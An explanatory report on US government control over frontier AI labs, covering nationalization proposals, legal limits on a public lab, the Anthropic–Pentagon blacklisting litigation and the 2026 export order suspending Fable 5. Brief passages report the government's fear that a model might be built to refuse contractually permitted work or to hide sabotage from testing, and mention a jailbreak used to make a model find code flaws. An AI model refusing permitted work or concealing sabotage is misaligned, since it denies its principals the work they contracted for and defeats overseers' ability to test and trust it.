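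Raising the caps wouldn't be enough. The competitive civil service is largely closed to noncitizens, who include many AI researchers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months and that a top-secret clearance can take more than a year.

The government has begun to loosen some of these rules. Its Tech Force program lets technologists take leave from a private employer, join the government full-time and keep their deferred compensation. By June 2026, the program had hired about 200 people across more than 20 agencies, according to *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026). That is enough people to be useful as advisers to agencies, but too few to staff one frontier lab.

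### Buying computers and paying for them

Federal agencies generally have to let suppliers compete for their contracts. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office and can usually hold up the contract until the office decides, which can take up to 100 days. Lawsuits can last much longer. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon sued. The Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021, saying it no longer met the department's needs.

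An agency can award a contract without competition if its need is urgent, but not if poor planning caused the urgency. A government lab that bought extra computing capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did, would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have planned ahead. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists procurement and budgeting among the barriers that already slow agencies' efforts to modernize their technology.

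Budgeting would be the bigger change for a lab. Agencies must normally hand what they earn to the Treasury, so a lab couldn't spend its sales revenue on chips unless Congress allowed it. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend, or promise to spend, more than Congress has provided, and knowingly doing so is a crime. A government lab's managers could not take on commitments like Anthropic's $895.4 billion without special authority from Congress.

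If Congress fails to pass a budget, most agency staff have to stop working, except on tasks that protect life or property. That happened for 43 days in the fall of 2025. During a similar shutdown, a government lab could probably keep running a model that hospitals relied on, but it might have to suspend a training run unless Congress had given it funding that lasted more than a year.

### Ethics rules and inspectors general

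It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings and approved cases. An engineer with a million dollars of Nvidia stock would have to sell it, get a waiver or stay out of decisions about chips. The Institute for Law & AI warns that private-sector experts may refuse short government jobs because they would have to give up stock options and accept limits on their later work.

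Large agencies also have an inspector general, who audits them, reports to Congress and can subpoena documents. At a government lab, that official could investigate whether managers had skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. But an inspector general's independence depends partly on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials.

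### What the Constitution would forbid

The First Amendment would bar a government lab from closing an account because of the user's views, though it doesn't stop a private lab from refusing customers over their politics. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the University of Virginia, a public university, couldn't refuse to pay a student paper's printing costs on the ground that the paper promoted Christianity.

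How the First Amendment would apply to the model's own answers is a harder question. The government may take sides when it speaks for itself, and in 2015 the Supreme Court treated Texas license plate designs as government speech. On that reasoning, a president could have the government's model praise the administration's tax policy, and users would have no free speech claim. In 2017, however, the Court held that trademarks are private speech because the government registers them but doesn't write them. A court might therefore treat the model's answer as government speech when a user asks it to evaluate a tax bill, but not when a user asks for help writing a speech against the bill.

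Private labs scan conversations for signs of misuse. If government staff did the same, the scans would be searches under the Fourth Amendment wherever users had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The agency would then need a warrant, the user's consent or another exception to the warrant requirement. The Supreme Court said in 1878 that postal officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter. In 2001 it ruled against a public hospital in South Carolina that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police, holding that the hospital needed the patients' consent. A lab could ask users to agree to safety scans, but a judge might not accept a line in the terms of service as consent to a police search.

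A government lab might also have to give users notice and a chance to object before closing their accounts. The best precedent is a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cut off their gas and electricity. Due process protects only benefits to which people have a legal claim, and state law gave those customers a right to service. A statute that guaranteed everyone access to a government model would create such a claim, but one that let the lab decide who gets access might not.

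### Suing the lab and copying its work

People can sue the United States only where Congress has agreed to it, a principle called sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence suits, but the injured person must file a claim with the agency first, a judge decides the case without a jury, and the court can't award punitive damages. The act doesn't allow suits for libel or misrepresentation, or over decisions that involve policy judgment.

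So if a government chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime, that person couldn't sue the government for libel. Representative Jayapal has linked the death of Sam, a 19-year-old, to ChatGPT's advice about drugs. Sam's mother would have had a harder case against an agency than against OpenAI. She would have had to prove that government employees were negligent, and the agency would have replied that how cautious to make a model is a policy decision. Her case would have been stronger if the employees had broken a specific safety rule. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that federal officials had ignored mandatory requirements when approving it.

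Work that federal employees do as part of their jobs gets no copyright in the United States, so anyone who lawfully obtained a government lab's new code could reuse it. The lab could still keep the code secret and hold copyrights that the company had transferred to it.

Government status would help an AI lab in disputes over training data. An author whose book the government copies without permission can sue for money, but can't get a court order to stop the copying. A judge could therefore order a government lab to pay for its training data, but not to withdraw a model.

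### Government bodies that escape some of these rules

Congress could make a lab a government corporation, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, instead of putting it inside an ordinary agency. The TVA funds itself by selling electricity and bonds. It hires outside the civil service and has paid its chief executive more than $7 million in some years. People can sue it much as they would a private company. In 2019, in a suit by a man injured when his boat hit a power line, the Supreme Court ruled that the TVA's commercial work doesn't get the protection ordinary agencies have from lawsuits over their policy judgments. But Congress limits the TVA's outstanding bonds to $30 billion, about one-thirtieth of Anthropic's spending commitments.

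Congress turned the Post Office Department into the Postal Service in 1970 and exempted it from the Administrative Procedure Act and from most laws on federal contracts and budgets. The Postal Service must still answer public records requests, but it can withhold commercial information that a well-run business would keep private, including information its own staff produced. A government AI lab would benefit from the same exemption.

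The Constitution binds both government agencies and government corporations. The Supreme Court has applied it even to Amtrak, which Congress had declared not to be part of the government.

A government laboratory can also avoid the civil service by having a contractor run it and employ its staff, as the California Institute of Technology does at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Commerce to create an AI laboratory on this model, partly so that the laboratory could recruit from the same pool as industry. The government limits how much of any one contractor employee's pay it will reimburse, but the limit is more than $600,000 a year, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

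Such laboratories still depend on appropriations, and recent ones have taken about 18 months to set up, according to the federation. It also reports complaints that the Department of Energy began to micromanage its laboratories after tightening oversight. Their legal purpose also limits their use, because an agency must show that existing sources can't meet its need before creating one. This requirement suits research on dangerous models much better than selling a chatbot to millions of people.

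| Obligation | Ordinary agency | Tennessee Valley Authority | Postal Service | Contractor-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on new rules | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Mostly no | No |
| Public records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, except ordinary business secrets | Only for records the government holds or owns |
| Federal pay limits | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the government limits what it reimburses |
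| Annual appropriations | Yes | No; it sells electricity | Mostly no; it sells postage | Yes, through its contract |
| Constitutional limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the government's role |
| Injury suits | Under the Federal Tort Claims Act | Directly, under broader rules | Under the Federal Tort Claims Act | Against the contractor, which may share some government defenses |

### Schneier and Sanders's proposal

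In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They reason that the labs may never make a lasting profit, even though people find their products useful, because new models lose their value within months and cheap competitors hold down prices.

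One proposal would split each AI company in two. A public institution like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, would develop the models. Computing would be run like a public electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on balancing customers' fees against the need to raise money for new equipment. The public labs would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and limit training according to its cost and public benefit.

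The condition for this plan had not been met by December 2026. Investors had just bought Anthropic's shares in a record offering, and even before that sale, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand. The company could still fail if demand collapsed, because of its computing commitments. A takeover at that point would be much cheaper than one today, because the shares would be worth little and a buyer in bankruptcy could decline to take on many of the old contracts.

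Running the lab afterward would be harder. Schneier and Sanders say Congress oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development, and Anthropic's commitments alone equal more than four years of that spending. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a public lab could train fewer models, but it would then probably fall behind Google and the Chinese labs unless they also slowed down.

#### Would the researchers stay?

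Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. They hope that many would stay for the mission, which the labs' founders said drew them to the work. Pay might also fall across the AI industry if investors lost faith in it.

But Google can pay researchers from the profits of its other businesses, so staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might still have better offers after a crash at both companies. Researchers can also leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The government can buy computers and weights, but much of a lab's knowledge is in its employees' heads. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, discusses this as a problem of "tacit knowledge".

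Civil service pay is the weakest part of the plan, and it isn't essential. Schneier and Sanders want the research side to resemble national laboratories. Contractors run most of those laboratories, so the staff aren't on federal pay scales. Congress could have contractors run the AI lab too, but taxpayers would then fund the high salaries that Schneier and Sanders want to end.

#### Could cities run the computers?

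About 2,000 American communities have public power companies, which are a precedent for local ownership of computing. But Anthropic rents most of its computers, so a city would inherit little equipment and would have to buy data centers or take over leases. If the city's prices rose, customers could switch to a cheaper cloud company elsewhere, which households can't do with electricity.

Public power companies have also made expensive mistakes. In 1983 a group of them in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two nuclear plants that they had canceled partly because they had overestimated demand for electricity. AI chips become outdated much faster than power plants, so local taxpayers or bondholders could lose money in the same way. A city could reduce that risk by building only for schools, hospitals and other customers that had signed long contracts.

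#### Who would control the models?

Government ownership would also put a powerful technology under people who already command the police and the army. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that officials would decide which uses of AI were socially desirable, and he sees dangers for speech and freedom. The First Amendment might not prevent a president from slanting the model's answers. Making the lab a government corporation would not reliably protect it from presidential control either. The Tennessee Valley Authority is a government corporation, and the president can dismiss its directors. In 2025 such dismissals left its board without enough members to make many decisions for months.

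Supporters of public ownership reply that private control is concentrated too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Voters have no say over either group, whereas they can remove a president, and Congress can hold hearings and cut off an agency's money.

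Elections are a slow way, though, to stop officials from using a model to watch critics or influence voters. Public ownership would be safer if Congress spread control among several laboratories with different managers, as it did with nuclear weapons design in 1952, when Livermore opened as a rival to Los Alamos. Congress would also need to bar officials from reading users' conversations without a warrant. Schneier and Sanders promise democratic oversight but don't explain how they would stop a president from misusing the labs.

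### A public AI service beside private labs

A public AI service would avoid some of these dangers because it would not replace the private labs. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the government build its own data centers, organize public data, train models and hire experts. The service could serve only government agencies, or researchers and the public as well.

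The service would still have all the duties of an agency, but they would do less damage. Researchers who wanted stock could work for a private lab, and a user who didn't trust the government could choose another model. A budget shutdown would interrupt one service instead of the country's main source of AI. The public service could also concentrate on safety research, veterans' benefits or other work that companies neglect because it earns little, without having to match the best private model.

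Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the service would also strengthen the government's position as a customer, because officials would have an alternative if a contractor raised its prices or withdrew over a political disagreement. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubted that a major technology company would ever withdraw for that reason and asked for an example. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War argued publicly over the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its models. The dispute supports the worry about depending on a contractor, although the government had other suppliers.

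Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle. He rejects the idea that a sense of mission will make experts affordable, and points out that the Department of Energy already builds supercomputers successfully with contractors. His criticism applies more strongly to a plan to compete with the frontier labs than to a small team that tests models and advises agencies. The Federation of American Scientists compares the larger version of its proposed laboratory to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year. The laboratory would mostly evaluate existing models, which costs far less than training new ones.

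Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has abused its power, including by spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public service. Those protections would matter even if private alternatives existed, because people who depend on public benefits might have to use the government's model whether they trusted it or not.

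The United States has taken only small steps toward such a service. Sitaraman and Pascal criticize the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing time, for relying on equipment and services contributed by technology companies. Other governments have taken different approaches. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compare nine governments and find four approaches, ranging from paying companies to provide AI to running a public option. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recommended public AI in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, two months before their takeover proposal, as a complement to regulating private companies. They thought public AI would influence those companies more than buying their shares, which could give the government a reason to protect its investment.

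## What control over AI labs has the US government exercised since 2025?

Since 2025 the federal government has controlled frontier labs through contract terms, a blacklisting, an export order and requests that it calls voluntary. Its most forceful step came on June 12, 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for every customer. Most of these steps reduced the number of people who could use a model, whereas utility law usually increases it.

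### The government as a customer

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, to make labs report on their largest training runs and their safety tests.

In July 2025 Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write this requirement into their contracts. It applied only to labs that sold to the government.

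Also in July 2025, the Department of War (then called the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good relationship up to that point. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

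That fall the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law had been written without AI's capabilities in mind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, including those with Anthropic's competitors.

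Up to that point, the department was acting like any large customer that insists on its own terms. The dispute became unusual when the department threatened to do more than switch suppliers.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

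Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a defense order and fill it before other customers' orders. Trump invoked the act in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. This power is the closest thing in this record to a utility's duty to serve, but using it on an AI lab would have helped only one customer, the government.

The act might not have gotten Hegseth what he wanted. Its regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the two prohibitions were such terms. The department could have replied that Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for military customers. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to be better at prohibited tasks would have been harder, because the department would have been ordering a new product rather than an existing one.

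The two threats also contradicted each other, since using the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security and blacklisting implied that it was a danger. Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the Act in favor of the blacklisting. The threat to use the Act had lasted three days, and no court ruled on it.

### The blacklisting

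Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as War to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

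The March court decision, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, notes that these announcements would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. They would also have barred a company that used Claude in a customer service chatbot from being a defense contractor. The government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company.

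The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency told teams using Claude to pause work.

The formal designations followed in early March and relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of the military code, is a 2010 law that lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage them. The second was section 4713 of federal contracting law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress added that section in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on March 9.

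Talks continued after the department finalized the designation on March 3. The next day, the official who had written the case for the designation emailed Amodei new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

### Why two courts disagreed

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's contractor boycott and the section 3252 designation. The ban and the boycott had been in effect for about four weeks. The government appealed the ruling.

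Lin made her decision permanent on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond first. She also found that section 3252 was meant for adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and that it gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin said the department could still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

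The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But the country was in an active military conflict, and they gave more weight to the department's control over its AI supply than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the department reaffirmed the designation while the case was pending.

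At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the contract allowed, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

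The judges were interpreting different statutes, but they also disagreed about how much evidence the government needed. The department first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. It stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The department's remaining fear was that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. That is possible in principle, and the department's tests might miss behavior that a developer had deliberately hidden. The department also had some grounds for doubting Anthropic as a supplier. One official said that Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to the two prohibitions.

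But a hidden flaw could come from any lab, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government distinguished Anthropic from its competitors by saying it no longer trusted the company, partly because of what Anthropic had told the press. On that evidence, Lin's account of the government's motive is more convincing, though the Washington court deferred much more to the department on security.

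The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in military work, but Lin's order protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its unrelated business with defense contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

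### Mythos Preview and the June 2 order

During this lawsuit, other parts of the government were trying to work with Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials first because the model was unusually good at hacking. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and Amodei was discussing it with the White House.

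When Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model that wasn't available to the public, the White House objected through an informal request. The request mattered less once Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public on June 9.

By then Trump had signed an order on how the government should examine such models. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but withdrew it, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

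In an order signed on June 2, Trump asked AI labs to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), officials decide which models qualify partly through classified tests run by the NSA. The final order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14.

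Lawyers and reporters have differed on what follows the 30 days. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says a broader release does. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lab next gives the model to other "trusted partners", who use it to protect critical infrastructure. On BGR's reading, the public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first.

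The order does not require labs to get a license or penalize those that decline to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls it the first order to give the federal government a role in assessing advanced models' security capabilities before trouble occurs, and suggests that taking part may become an industry norm. Agencies had 60 days to set up the system, but events overtook them within ten days.

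### The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, offered to fewer users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not affect Anthropic's older models.

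Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* explains that the company had no way to apply the rule only to foreigners. Checking each subscriber's nationality would have been hard, and many people use a model through another company's software, in which case Anthropic may know only which company is paying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that an automated agent could break the rule by passing a foreign employee's request to one of the models.

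#### The legal basis

A government official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The department controls most commercial exports under a 2018 statute, and its rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Congress exempted decisions under that statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a lab generally couldn't challenge such an order as arbitrary. It would mainly have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers.

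The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the government using export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law traditionally covers things a foreigner receives, such as chips, software or technical plans. It applies awkwardly to Fable 5, because users received answers while the model stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that selling remote computing capacity was not, on its own, an export. Anthropic could have used that advice to argue that selling access to a model wasn't one either.

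#### The reason for it

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new release by every lab, since nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

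Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the risk sound small. The government may also have known things it didn't want to put in a letter. The model was three days old and related to one that Anthropic itself had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release, and no statute set out how officials could suspend it. Still, an order based on users' nationality was a poor fit for the problem, because American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and Anthropic's foreign engineers were more likely to be fixing it than exploiting it.

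Anthropic said officials should be able to block the release of unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Fortune reported that Anthropic complied with the order and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Fable 5 was on the market again by July, when its price appeared in a comparison of the leading models. The interruption was short, but users got no notice, and Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. Section 214 requires telephone carriers to get permission before they end a service, whereas the government made Anthropic end one within hours.

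### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Later in June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman. A person familiar with the talks said that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. The same person said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

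OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 partners. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" but that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 in the meantime. The center began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models before release. It has no power to license or ban a model. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the center's questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, and released the model to the public in July.

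Axios first reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June 2 order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

This was legally correct, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on the first day without breaking any known rule. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models off the market, and OpenAI had good reason to think the department could do the same to GPT-5.6. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also reportedly wanted agencies to approve GPT-5.6. OpenAI's choice was voluntary in that it could refuse, but refusing might have hurt it far more than a few weeks' delay.

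An informal request was also easier on OpenAI in some ways than the directive was on Anthropic. OpenAI knew about the concern before launch, could negotiate, and never had to withdraw a product from paying customers. The informal approach mostly disadvantages outsiders. Axios described officials and labs as settling access case by case, so a company that the government left off the list had no order to challenge in court and no published criteria to cite, even while a competitor used the new model.

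### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies in late September and announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as another head, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

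The force is supposed to coordinate the government's work on AI and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and the labs, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump didn't say what powers it would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A task force can't give itself authority that Congress hasn't granted, but its members already have some. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can fire its commissioners over policy. Even if the force has no powers of its own, it could make its members' powers easier to use together.

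### Who gained access and who lost it

The table classifies each step by the kind of control the government used and its effect on who could use a model.

| Step | Kind of control | Effect on access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality standards for agencies' models, July 2025 | Contract terms, required by a presidential order | Narrowed agencies' choice of models | No end date |
| "Any lawful use" clause, January 2026 | Contract terms | Widened what the military could do with models | No end date |
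| Defense Production Act, February | Informal threat | Would have widened the military's use of Claude | Dropped within days |
| Ban on Anthropic and contractor boycott, February | Formal orders | Narrowed it for agencies and contractors | Blocked in March, permanently in August |
| Supply chain designations, March | Two formal orders | Narrowed it for military work | One struck down; one upheld, with a rehearing request pending in November |
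| Objection on Mythos Preview, spring | Informal request | Narrowed it for organizations seeking access | Anthropic released a similar model in June |
| Early review of new models, June 2 | Formal order to agencies, but a request to labs | Officials and trusted partners go first; the public may wait | Voluntary |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, June 12 | Formal order | Ended it for all customers | Fable 5 back on sale by July |
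| GPT-5.6, June | Informal request | Narrowed it to about 20 partners | Public release in July |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Presidential announcement | None when announced | No powers specified at the announcement |

The two steps that clearly aimed to widen access would have widened it for the military, which already had a contract and plenty of bargaining power, whereas a utility regulator usually acts for customers who have neither. None of the steps set a price for the public or gave a right to service to startups like Windsurf, the coding company that Anthropic cut off in 2025.

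The difference comes partly from the government's purpose. Officials worried about hacking sensibly limit access to powerful models so that fewer dangerous people have them. But a government can limit access and still protect customers. Railroads, for example, must carry chlorine for any shipper that follows the safety rules. In 2026 federal officials decided who could not have certain AI models, and sometimes who could have them first, but they never required a lab to serve everyone who met the conditions.

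## When would government ownership or pressure make a private AI lab part of the state?

The Constitution restrains the government, so a private lab has to respect its users' constitutional rights only where a court finds "state action", meaning that the lab's conduct is attributable to the government. Regulation alone almost never amounts to state action, and a small government shareholding doesn't either. A court would probably find state action if the government permanently controlled a lab's board, or if officials made a particular decision for the lab. Half-ownership, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, falls between these cases, and no court has settled how to treat it.

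### Why a regulated company stays private

On October 11, 1971, the Metropolitan Edison Company cut off the electricity at Catherine Jackson's home in York, Pennsylvania, saying that nobody was paying the bills. She sued, arguing that the company had denied her due process by giving her no notice, hearing or chance to pay. Like a typical utility, Metropolitan Edison held a certificate from the state commission and had a duty under state law to provide reasonably continuous service. The tariff it had filed reserved the right to disconnect customers who didn't pay.

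The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a court must look for a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the specific action the customer challenges, and he found none. Even if the state had given the company a monopoly, the monopoly had little to do with the disconnection. Supplying electricity, unlike running elections, was not traditionally and exclusively a government power. The commission had let the disconnection rule take effect, but it had never ordered the company to adopt the rule or held a hearing on it.

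Jackson also asked the Court to treat every business "affected with a public interest" as part of the state. Rehnquist replied that the phrase would cover doctors, lawyers and Leo Nebbia's grocery store, whose milk prices New York had regulated in the 1930s.

In the 1978 case, the Memphis utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill because the city owned it. Two customers with the same complaint could therefore have different constitutional rights, depending on who owned their utility.

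A legal duty to serve everyone doesn't make a company part of the state either. New York requires cable companies to set aside channels that the public can use for free, first come, first served. New York City chose a private nonprofit to run those channels in Manhattan. The nonprofit broadcast a film that criticized it, then suspended the two filmmakers, who sued under the First Amendment. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the nonprofit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that private groups have long hosted other people's speech, so hosting it is not exclusively a government function. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the city had obtained rights to the channels and hired the nonprofit to run them.

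Under the majority's reasoning, Congress could make a lab accept every customer without turning it into a government body. A customer the lab wrongly refused would complain under the utility statute instead of the Constitution.

### When the government answers for a private decision

The government can be responsible for a single decision by an otherwise private company. The Supreme Court set the usual standard in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about Medicaid patients in New York nursing homes. A committee of private doctors decided that two patients needed less intensive care and should move to cheaper facilities. State officials then prepared to stop paying unless the patients moved. The patients said they should have had better notice and a fair hearing.

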